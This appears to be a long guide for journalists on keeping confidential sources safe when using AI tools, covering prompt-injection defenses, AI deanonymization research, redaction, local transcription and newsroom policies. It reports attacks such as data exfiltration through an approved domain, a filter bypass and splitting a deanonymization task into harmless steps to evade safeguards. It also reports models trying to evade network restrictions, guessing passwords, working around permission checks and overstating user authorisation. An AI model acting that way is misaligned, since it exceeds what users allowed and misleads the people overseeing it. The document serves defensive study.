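**Blocked outgoing links.** In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the web requests through which ChatGPT could pass data to an attacker. It is available on personal accounts, including free ones, so freelancers can use it. Willison likes it because it uses fixed rules instead of relying on an AI to recognise attacks. ChatGPT loses some features in this mode, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it only for people whose work puts them at higher risk. An injected instruction can still make an answer wrong, so a reporter might get a misleading summary of a document even if no data leaks.

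Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites may not prevent a leak. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. In the Salesforce case, the approved list included an expired web domain, which the researchers were able to register.

**Human approval.** A person can check each action before the agent takes it, but people get used to clicking "OK". Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions. An editor who approves three outgoing emails a day would probably do better than a tester facing constant requests, so it makes sense to require approval for only a few actions, such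 as sending a message or sharing a file. Even then, approval covers only the actions that require it, and Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval.

A developer can limit the harm from injected instructions by building the agent so that a tip never influences which action it takes. For example, one model with no tools reads the tip and must answer with one of five categories, such as "health" or "sport". Ordinary software then moves the message to the matching folder. At worst, an injected instruction puts the message in the wrong folder. This design makes the agent less flexible, since it can't look up something mentioned in a tip.

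Microsoft has developed a more general version called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information flow control, in which software outside the model tracks where data came from and where it may go. If the hospital transcript carried a "newsroom only" label, the software could block any web request containing any part of it, regardless of the model's output. Someone has to label the files correctly, and the software may block harmless work. Willison warns that designs like these are for developers. They don't help a reporter who connects several ready-made tools to a chatbot herself.

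**Filters that look for attacks** are the easiest defense to add, since vendors often include them, and they make attacks less likely to succeed without removing features. But EchoLeak got past one, so a newsroom shouldn't rely on a filter alone to protect a source.

The hospital newsroom could reasonably use an agent that sorts tips one at a time, can't open web pages or send email, and has no access to the drive. The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise advises newsrooms to decide what staff may connect to these services. The agent could still sort tips, but the reporter would have to search her own files.

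### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose a source by making a mistake. Suppose the reporter asks it to send the draft to Chris, meaning her editor, and it sends the draft to another Chris in her address book, who works in the hospital's press office. Or she asks it to write to the hospital for comment, and it quotes the employee's description of the meeting. People make these mistakes too, but an agent can make them faster, and it may not detect that one fact in the transcript is more dangerous than the rest.

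Agents sometimes go beyond what users have allowed. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around network restrictions. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, and overstated what the user had authorised. In a newsroom, an agent that can't open a restricted folder might look for another copy of the file, even if nobody has bad intentions.

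Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. But an agent may still misaddress an email, and software that detects injected instructions won't catch that mistake because there is no injected instruction to find. Restricting the agent's access works against both injected instructions and mistakes. If the agent can only save drafts, the reporter has a chance to notice a wrong recipient before she sends the email, and if it can't open an interview transcript, it can't quote from it.

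## Does removing names before using an AI tool hide the source?

Removing names makes a source harder for a stranger to identify, but it does little against an employer who already has a list of suspects. In the usual method, as Bradshaw describes it, the journalist deletes identifying details or replaces them with IDs, and keeps the key outside the chat. The hospital employee might become "Person A", so anyone who obtains the chat doesn't also get the name. Bradshaw also warns of jigsaw identification, in which details that look harmless on their own together point to one person.

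Replacing a name with a placeholder leaves everything else in the transcript, such as the employee's department, night shifts and way of talking, and the meeting. If the reporter uploads a file instead of pasting text, the file's metadata goes with it, and a Word document's metadata may include the author's name. Placeholders can also attract attention. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that visible redactions show a document is sensitive, which may make it a target.

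### How a few facts leave one person

In the earlier count, the hospital started from its log of the 45 people who opened the file. Suppose the hospital, which has 3,000 staff, starts instead from the transcript, in which the reporter has replaced every name.

- The employee mentions a department where 150 of them work.
- Of those 150, 30 work nights.
- Of those 30, five attended the meeting.

If only one of the five is also among the 45 who opened the file, the hospital can identify the source without knowing when the recording began.

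A fact that applies to half the staff halves the list of possible sources, so 12 such facts could single out one person among 3,000 (2¹² = 4,096) if the facts are independent. Rarer facts narrow the list much faster. The department alone rules out 95% of the staff. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which a ZIP code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans, and another study in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

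### Matching an interview against the web

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists among them. From their 125 interviews, one model picked out 24 that seemed to discuss published work. An AI agent then searched the web for the publications and found convincing matches for six. Some of the matches were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

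Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the same scientists' interviews. They judged that it identified nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no answer for 22. They couldn't confirm these results because they didn't have the participants' names. They could check the answers in a separate test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users hadn't hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than a careful source.

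In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used AI to write 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the researchers knew the correct name for each. The five best AI setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The models often offered several names. In the six setups with the most reliable confidence ratings, 18% to 45% of all the names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the high-confidence names. Three models that anyone can download still identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

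Wen and Li tried all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and found only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to the risk an ordinary person faces from a stranger with a search engine.

All of these attackers started from public information. They would struggle to find a nurse whose shifts and meetings aren't on the web, but the hospital has the rosters and attendance lists. It would also have only 45 people to consider, and matching is easier with fewer candidates. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With a tenth of its answers wrong, their method found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

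### Turns of phrase

A model can sometimes recognise an author without searching for anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference that had never published the reviews or their authors' names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. In a sample of 2,000, giving the model a list of 3,672 reviewers raised the share to 76%. A hospital trying to identify a source could give a model its staff directory in the same way.

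The model can identify only people whose writing is already familiar to it. It identified none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar. Kelsey Piper reports the same limit in her article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, but it couldn't identify friends who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the group.

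Piper expects that within a year or two, companies will be able to identify who wrote anonymous workplace reviews. Employers don't have to wait for a model to learn their employees' style, because they already store their staff's memos, emails and reports, as *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) points out. The paper cites older software that needed only several thousand words to pick the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time. The hospital's list of 45 is about that long, but the software might do worse on an interview because people don't talk the way they write emails.

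Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested speech by giving models podcast transcripts and asking whether the speaker was the same. When the transcripts came from different episodes, the two best language models could be set to wrongly match 25% to 29% of different speakers while missing the same share of true matches. At that setting, a model would wrongly match about 12 innocent people among the hospital's 45 suspects. This is weak evidence alone, but it could shorten a list. The hospital would also need transcripts of each suspect talking, which an AI notetaker in staff meetings could provide. Models did worse with excerpts of about 50 words, so a short quotation is less identifying than a full transcript.

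### The voice itself

The employee's voice is still in the recording after their name is cut. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) lists age, gender, health and ethnic origin among the things speech can reveal. To match a voice to a particular person, software needs other recordings of that person, as *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) assumes in its tests. The hospital may have some, such as voicemails or recorded meetings.

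Software can disguise a source's voice before the reporter uploads a recording of a 60-minute interview. But *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) warns that in a long recording, the speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure can still identify them.

### What automatic redaction misses

Most redaction programs look for names, email addresses, dates and similar items. Wen and Li tested one of them, Microsoft's free tool Presidio, on 143 of their interviews in which at least one AI setup had already identified the person. Redaction lowered the average identification rate across 12 setups only from 75% to 62%, and at least one setup still named the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. It left most of the description of a person's job, project and dates because that information was in ordinary phrases.

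Having an AI reword the text as well lowered the average to 46%. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. A journalist might also later mistake a false detail for something the source said.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured how much useful information different redaction methods destroy. They used each method to redact 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an AI agent had linked to a person or a small group, then had three AI models try to identify the interviewees again. To measure how much useful information was left, they paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what that person said, and checked how many pairs a model could still recover after redaction.

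| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One request to an AI, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One request to an AI, with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method, set to look for details specific to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
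| Random word replacement at its strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

A reporter who asks a chatbot to anonymise a transcript is using one of the two single-request methods, and has already given the original to the chatbot's vendor. AURA has a similar problem because it starts by having an AI with web access look for details that could identify the person. For a confidential interview, this step could send the transcript to an outside company and clues about the source to a search engine.

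A redaction program on the newsroom's own computer avoids this, but it still misses some identifying details. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a fully local program for Greek hospital notes that removed 98.49% of direct identifiers and 93.42% of indirect ones, but damaged 2.82% of the clinical details it should have kept. It missed 271 identifiers in 500 notes, about one for every two notes. In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues found that Phi, a local model, caught just over 91% of the sensitive data in interview transcripts. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) gives an example of a standard tool removing the first three digits of a phone number and leaving the other seven.

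These scores measure how many marked items a program found, not whether the remaining text identifies someone. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) criticises this way of testing because it ignores subtler clues. A program could find 99% of the identifiers in the hospital interview and still leave in the mention of the meeting, which could identify the source.

Removing more details can make the text useless for some tasks. *Tau-Eval* (2025) found that models could still judge whether a redacted text was positive or negative, but did much worse at drawing medical conclusions or detecting fake news. If the hospital reporter removes the department, the night shifts and the meeting, a chatbot can still tell her that the employee is worried, but it can't help her work out whether the department had enough nurses at night, which is what her story is about.

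### The chat log and the published story

Redacting a prompt protects only the copy that goes to the AI company. Anyone who obtains the chat log can still see whatever the reporter left in, including unpublished details. OpenAI similarly argued that removing names wouldn't make its users' conversations safe to hand over.

The hospital can also analyse the published story without having any log. If the story says that a night worker in the department described the meeting, the hospital can narrow its search to five people, however carefully the reporter redacted her prompts. But if the story says only "a hospital employee" and quotes one sentence, the log puts the source at much greater risk than the story does.

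The reporter therefore has to check the prompt and the draft separately. For each detail in the draft, she needs to know how many people in the hospital's records it fits. The employee may be the best person to ask, because they know who was at the meeting. Asking a chatbot to guess the source from the draft would put the same details in another log.

### When redaction is enough

Redaction is enough if the remaining text could describe many people, even when the hospital compares it with its own records. A reporter could reasonably remove the names from a staffing table that the hospital has already published and ask a chatbot to check the totals. Bradshaw also suggests describing a document instead of uploading it. The reporter could ask how hospitals usually calculate safe staffing at night, without mentioning this hospital or the file.

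She shouldn't upload material from a confidential source to an outside company if it describes events that few people witnessed, contains the source's voice, or comes from a document that few people could open. The transcript and the recording both describe events that few people witnessed, and the recording also contains the source's voice. Few people could open the 40-page file, and even with every name removed, the hospital could recognise it and look up the 45 people who opened it.

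## Can a newsroom use AI without handing the material to an outside company?

A newsroom can run AI models on its own computers, so that no outside company receives the source material. This works well for transcription. A small desktop computer can turn the 60-minute hospital interview into text in under four minutes. Models that fit on a laptop can also search and summarise documents, although they are slow and a reporter has to check their answers. A newsroom that needs a stronger model can rent one under zero data retention or use an encrypted chatbot, but it then depends on another company's systems.

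### Four arrangements compared

A local model is an AI model that runs on the user's own device or the newsroom's own servers. The first two rows of the table describe local models.

| Arrangement | Who can read the material | Who could receive a legal demand for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the reporter's laptop or phone | The reporter, and anyone who gets into the unlocked device | The reporter; her newsroom | Seizure, hacking, automatic backups |
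| Model on the newsroom's servers | Reporters with access; the newsroom's administrators | The newsroom | Poor security; logs of what reporters typed |
| Rented cloud with zero data retention | The vendor's software while it answers; its staff in exceptional cases | The vendor, for anything it kept; the newsroom, for its own copies | Exceptions in the contract, which the newsroom can't check |
| Encrypted chatbot | The reporter; the software in a sealed part of the server | The reporter; the operator, which should have only encrypted chats and account records | Flaws in the chips or the software |

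If a newsroom runs an AI model on its own computers, investigators who want an interview have to seek it from the reporter or the newsroom, because no vendor has a copy. A zero data retention agreement with a vendor is less reliable protection, because its exceptions may let the vendor keep some of the text.

### Transcribing an interview on a laptop

Reporters can download Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, for free and run it entirely on their own computer. Software converts the recording to a standard format and gives it to Whisper in 30-second pieces. The model's encoder turns the sound into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to predict the words one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply.

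In *Transcription without the fuss*, Hall (2026) compared two versions of Whisper with Nvidia's Parakeet on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory, a computer Apple launched at $599 in 2024. He blocked network access while the models ran. The test recording was a four-person meeting lasting 26 minutes and 23 seconds.

| Model | Time for the meeting | Time for a 60-minute interview at the same speed | Word error rate |
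|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 40 seconds | 1 minute 31 seconds | 35.1% |
| Whisper turbo | 99 seconds | 3 minutes 46 seconds | 32.6% |
| Parakeet | 67 seconds | 2 minutes 33 seconds | 28.2% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Hall scored only 900 words of a group conversation and counted fillers such as "um", so these rates may be less alarming than they look. When he compared transcripts of short clips without knowing which model had produced each, he most often preferred those from Whisper small, which had the worst error rate.

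Models do much better on the usual benchmarks. In March 2026 the AI company Cohere released a downloadable model with an average word error rate of 5.42% on eight sets of English recordings, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. If the hospital interview has 9,000 words, Cohere's model would make about 490 errors at that rate and Whisper about 670. Cohere's model also narrowly beat commercial services from Zoom (5.47%) and ElevenLabs (5.83%), so a reporter working in English may lose no accuracy by keeping the recording on her own computer.

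Commercial services may still be better for some recordings. In November 2025, they ranked ahead on long recordings in Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). In September 2026, Microsoft released a service that it says beats Whisper large-v3 and several commercial rivals (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*, 2026).

The choice of local transcription model depends partly on the language. Whisper covers 99 languages, Parakeet 25 and Cohere's model 14. Cohere warns that its model is inconsistent when speakers switch between languages. The model also doesn't label speakers or add timestamps, though other free software can add the speaker labels. *Transcribing my old podcast locally with open-source AI* (2026) describes using a laptop to transcribe about ten hours of two-person interviews and separate the speakers in one evening.

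Running Whisper directly means typing commands, which puts many reporters off, but easier options are appearing. The Ubuntu operating system now includes local dictation, according to *Local AI Weekly #10* (Prakash, 2026). *transcribe.cpp* (Pais, 2026) lets developers build more than 60 speech models into apps for Mac, Windows and Linux. In a MacStories test, Apple's own speech engine transcribed a 34-minute video in 45 seconds on a Mac.

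An app on a reporter's computer may still send audio elsewhere. KDnuggets' *Free Transcription with Speakr* recommends a program that newsrooms can host themselves, but cautions that most of the program's transcription options rely on outside services. A reporter can test an app by turning off the wifi and transcribing a harmless recording. If the transcription fails, the app probably needs a server. If it works, the app could still upload something when the computer reconnects, so a computer that never goes online is safer for an interview with a confidential source.

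### When the model invents a passage

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. When the audio gives the decoder little information, it tends to produce plausible text instead of stopping. Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, and it wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of background noise without speech and for 97% of 600 music clips.

The problem is much rarer in speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of more than 13,000 transcribed clips. If that rate applied to the 120 half-minute pieces of the hospital interview, about one would contain an invented passage. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer, which is worrying for interviews with nervous sources.

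Software can remove silences from a recording before Whisper transcribes it. Developers can also train the model to output nothing when no one is speaking, but this may make it miss real speech. One version trained this way wrote words for 7 of the 42 background-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the short phrases in another test, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. His best version wrote words for one of the 42 clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings that contained no voices.

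In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal values as it ran. This cut the share of non-speech clips whose transcripts contained invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%.

Paying a vendor doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because many commercial systems use Whisper too. Whichever tool the reporter uses, she needs to listen to every passage she plans to quote.

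### Phones that copy recordings to the cloud

Recent iPhones can transcribe recordings in the Voice Memos app, and Google's Pixel phones can do so in the Recorder app. The Freedom of the Press Foundation lists both among the ways to transcribe without a transcription service. But a phone that transcribes an interview locally can still copy it to the owner's cloud account.

If Voice Memos syncs with iCloud, Apple holds the encryption keys by default, according to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*. It could decrypt the hospital interview if it received a warrant. With the optional Advanced Data Protection setting, only the user's devices have the keys to most iCloud data, including voice memos and backups. Apple can still read some metadata, such as when someone created a note and the time and size of each backup. The simplest precaution is to turn off syncing for Voice Memos and exclude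 the recording from backups. This is especially useful in the UK, where Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in February 2025.

On a Pixel, a setting called "Back up & sync" copies recordings to the user's Google account. Google's *Find, back up & manage recordings on your Pixel device* explains that people can use Recorder without an account, which keeps the recordings on the phone. Another setting, on by default, makes a second copy that other apps can open if they have permission to read the phone's storage. Deleting the recording in Recorder doesn't delete this copy, so a reporter should turn the setting off before the interview.

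Some Recorder features can also send material to Google. "Transcribe again" may process the audio on Google's servers, and summaries in some languages may need an internet connection, according to Google's *Create, edit & manage transcriptions*. A reporter trying to fix a poor transcript could therefore upload the interview by accident.

### Searching documents with a local model

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the model's parameters. A laptop needs enough memory to hold them:

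memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 40 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for most laptops. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a process called quantisation, reduces this to about 10 GB but loses some accuracy. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested three quantised models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They used 64 articles and reports about AI and the environment, and 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. Their software had the model summarise the collection, plan five to seven lines of inquiry, search for each one and write short reports. A final step combined the reports. Every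 claim had a code linking it to a passage in a document. A typical run took two to three hours.

The cited passages supported at least 92% of the claims in the short reports. The researchers gave each invented claim one point if minor, two if major and three if critical, then calculated the average total per report. Qwen scored 1.83 on the environment collection and 1.00 on the golf course documents. GPT-OSS scored 1.50 on the golf course documents but 22.50 on the environment collection, possibly because it mixed in facts about that subject from its training. Gemma scored 8.57 on the environment collection and ran out of memory on the golf course documents.

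The final step repeated errors from the short reports, and in the golf course test Qwen added two severe fabrications. For leaked documents, a newsroom could stop at the short reports and have a reporter check each citation. In the hospital case, the reporter could read the 40-page file herself in less time than one of these runs took.

These tests date from September 2025, and newer small models are probably better. Hagar and colleagues didn't test a leading commercial service on the same documents, so their results don't show how much accuracy a newsroom loses by running a model on a laptop instead. There seems to be no good 2026 figure for that loss on journalists' documents.

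A newsroom server can hold a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fits on a single AI chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, needs about 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it takes several of these chips.

A downloaded model also stays the same until the newsroom replaces it. GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive* (2026) describes an instruction to ChatGPT's underlying model that worked in April 2023 but not in May, because the model had changed without warning. La Silla Vacía, a Colombian news site, later kept a spreadsheet of fixed questions and expected answers, which it used for testing whenever it changed a model or a prompt. Other newsrooms could test a local model in the same way before using it on leaked material.

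### Tools that newsrooms have built

Some newsrooms have written their own software, but an in-house tool may still run on an outside company's computers. The Guardian's *transcription-service* uses Whisper to transcribe audio and video that journalists upload, so the recordings don't have to go to a transcription company. However, as of January 2025, its public code relied on Amazon Web Services for passwords and for the queue of transcription jobs. Amazon could receive a legal demand for anything it stores.

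The same is true of document search. In January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the Reuters Institute, the BBC copied the files into its own database, and the Guardian used an internal system called Giant, which searches documents by keyword and file type. The Miami Herald used Pinpoint, a Google tool, and Everlaw, a commercial platform for reviewing legal documents.

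*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that The New York Times built. A reporter typed a question, a language model turned it into database queries, and the agent wrote a report with links to the documents. It also compared the findings with earlier coverage to show what was new. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and its reports had contributed to at least 20 published stories. The Times ran the chat interface itself but kept the documents in Google's BigQuery database and used a Google model to help find duplicate pages.

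Using Google was reasonable for the Epstein files because the government had already published them, but the same design would have given Google the leaked hospital file. For confidential documents, Nguyen and colleagues mention an alternative called Semantra. It searches by meaning without writing answers, so it can't invent any, and it runs on the user's own computer.

Figures for cost and staffing are scarce. The Times had a prototype answering questions two days after the release and opened the agent to reporters eight days later, but it has a dedicated AI team. The Guardian's *Recognising ‘bad actors’ in data leaks with AI* describes an earlier project in which staff labelled more than 4,000 examples by hand to train a prototype that matched names in leaks to a database.

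Smaller newsrooms can reuse free code such as Bellingcat's *whisperbox-transcribe*, which runs Whisper on a newsroom's own server, although it was last changed in April 2024. Good Tape also began as a newsroom tool but is now a commercial product. Tech.eu's *How Danish transcription platform Good Tape grew from a newsroom hack* (2025) reports that it has 2.5 million users. Good Tape writes summaries with its own language model rather than OpenAI's, but it is still an outside vendor to most newsrooms.

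### Chatbots that the operator can't read

Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike has built Confer, a chatbot designed to keep conversations secret from the company running it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. People with enough technical knowledge can also check that the server is running the published code.

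The model still needs readable text, so Confer has to decrypt each prompt somewhere. It uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps part of a server's memory sealed off from the people who run the server. In outline, this works as follows:

1. The processor encrypts an area of memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator's staff and the server's other software can't read what is there.
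2. When software starts in that area, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it, a number that would change if anyone altered the code. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is a hardware attestation.
3. The reporter's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the sealed area can read it. The model answers there, and the reply returns encrypted.

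The attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. If a court ordered the operator to add code that copied a reporter's chats, the software's fingerprint would change and her app could refuse to connect. An ordinary vendor could make the same change without her app detecting it.

The check doesn't prove that the published code is free of mistakes or that anyone has read it closely. The reporter also has to trust the chip makers and the app on her own device, which does the checking. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of servers with Intel and AMD processors and extracted secret keys. Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected server look like a sealed one. The attack requires physical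 access, which rules out most hackers but not a data centre employee or a government that seizes the machine.

Encryption also doesn't hide the fact that a reporter has an account, and the operator may know when she uses it.

Confer's free version uses a limited model that may refuse some questions, including ones that China would censor, so it would be a poor choice for a story about the detention of Uyghurs. The paid version offers other models. For material too large for a laptop, Confer offers better protection than a vendor's promise not to look, but it is still riskier than an offline computer for an interview that could send someone to prison.

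### If someone takes or hacks the laptop

Keeping everything on a laptop gives investigators and thieves one obvious thing to take. If the FBI searched the hospital reporter's home, as it searched Hannah Natanson's, it might find the recording, the transcript and the saved chats on one disk.

Disk encryption helps, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that it protects files only when the computer is off or nobody has typed the password since it started. A sleeping laptop may therefore be much easier to search than one that is shut down. Encryption also doesn't stop malware on a running computer from opening the same files the reporter can.

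However, a reporter who uses an online chatbot also has a laptop that can be seized, and it is often logged in to her chatbot account. A local model removes the vendor's copy without adding a device to seize. If she transcribes the hospital interview on a separate computer that never goes online, a hacker can't reach it through the internet either. She would have to move the recording by cable or memory card, then delete it from her phone and the card. This is a nuisance for routine interviews but manageable for the few that could ruin someone's life if exposed.

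### Whether a small newsroom can run its own server

A large AI company has full-time security staff, while a small newsroom may have one person handling all its IT. If that person forgets an update or leaves a database open, the newsroom's server could be less safe than the vendor's. Large companies also make mistakes, as DeepSeek did when it left chat logs exposed. A newsroom can also limit its server to the office network, whereas a vendor has to accept connections from customers everywhere. But a newsroom with nobody to install updates is probably better off with a few well-protected laptops than with a server.

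A court can still order a newsroom to hand over logs from its own server. OpenAI demanded the prompts from the Times's ChatExplorer, and a litigant could ask for the questions that reporters typed into the Epstein agent. A newsroom with its own server can at least choose to record who used the tool and when, without saving what they typed. It could still notice a stranger's login, and a litigant would find much less. The newsroom has to make this choice before a legal hold applies.

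Small newsrooms may also have nobody who can write the software, though AI coding tools have made this less of an obstacle. Hall used OpenAI's Codex to build his transcription program. A researcher at the Oxford e-Research Centre used GitHub Copilot to build a private system for transcribing sensitive interviews, and reported that Copilot cut the engineering time from months to weeks. A coding tool may send the files it reads to its vendor, so the developer should use it on a computer that holds no material from sources and test the program with harmless recordings.

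Maintaining the software is harder to hand over to a coding tool. Hall's program rejects some usable transcripts because a subtitle can end more than a second after the audio does, and he hasn't fixed this yet. A newsroom with no developer can avoid most of this work by installing a ready-made transcription app on one laptop. Someone would still need to check the app's settings after each update, in case a new version turns on cloud backup.

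## What do newsroom rules and press-freedom groups tell journalists and sources to do?

Many newsrooms tell journalists to keep confidential material out of AI tools, but they often allow AI transcription without explaining which recordings a reporter may upload. Press-freedom groups are more specific about what to use instead, and since September 2026 one of them has warned sources to avoid chatbots while preparing to contact a journalist.

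### How eight newsrooms treat confidential material

*Standards around generative AI* (Barrett, 2023) set out rules for the Associated Press (AP), an international news agency. Some newspapers have since added AI to their general codes, as The Guardian did in its *GNM editorial code of practice* (2026). Others have separate policies, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI Usage Policy* (updated 3 December 2025). *Core principles* covers Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), a regional US broadcaster. The non-profit news site Coda Story has an *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which took effect on 22 July.

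The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies to its student reporters. LatAm Journalism Review's *How legacy news organizations in Latin America are building AI policies* describes the guidelines of the newspaper El Comercio. OpenNews, which supports journalists who work with technology, gives the rule at the Cuban news site elTOQUE.

| Newsroom | Rule on confidential material | Tools the rule covers |
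|---|---|---|
| AP (2023) | Urges staff to keep out confidential or sensitive information | AI tools |
| The Guardian | AI section doesn't mention it; a separate section covers source protection | None named |
| The Inquirer | Doesn't mention it | None named |
| OPB | Bans unpublished reporting, sensitive source material, interview transcripts, notes and off-the-record conversations | "Public AI systems" |
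| Coda Story | Bans anything that could identify a source, though one clause allows exceptions | External AI systems; one clause covers all AI tools |
| El Comercio | Bans confidential or sensitive information | AI tools |
| elTOQUE | Bans sources' personal identities | Public AI platforms |
| The Stanford Daily | Bans sources' identities and off-the-record information | Large language models |

Reporters at The Guardian and The Inquirer may still have internal rules about this, since organisations often have one policy for the public and more detailed rules for employees, as Anika Collier Navaroli explains in *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026).

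The Guardian's code also covers some of the risk outside its AI section. Journalists must attend training on source protection and check with the security team that their software is up to date. The code notes that British data protection law exempts journalism from many requirements, but never from the duty to keep personal data secure. A Guardian reporter who pasted a source's details into a personal chatbot account could break the paper's security rules, even though the AI section doesn't mention confidential material.

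### Which interviews may a reporter transcribe?

In July 2026, AP revised its guidelines to let journalists use AI for transcription and document summaries, among other tasks, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The list of permitted tasks doesn't show whether AP has kept its 2023 advice on confidential information. If it has, AP allows reporters to transcribe confidential interviews with AI but advises them not to.

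OPB's policy has a similar problem: it lists transcription as something AI may help with, but bans uploading interview transcripts to "public AI systems" without defining the term. The rule might allow a reporter to upload the hospital interview to a paid Otter account if "public" means free chatbots that anyone can use, but would forbid it if "public" means any system outside OPB.

Coda has three clauses about sources that don't quite agree:

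- Staff need an editor's approval before they put source identities or confidential communications into an external AI tool.
- Anything that could identify a source stays out of external AI systems, with no exception for approval.
- Staff must not enter conversations with sources into AI tools at all. Coda calls this the one area where there is "no judgment call".

Taken literally, the third clause would ban AI transcription of any interview, even on an offline laptop. But elsewhere Coda's policy allows AI transcription as long as journalists check quotes against the audio. Coda reviews the policy every six months, so it could resolve this conflict in January 2027. The second clause is the most useful for the hospital reporter, because it would keep the recording away from outside companies and still let her use Whisper on her own computer.

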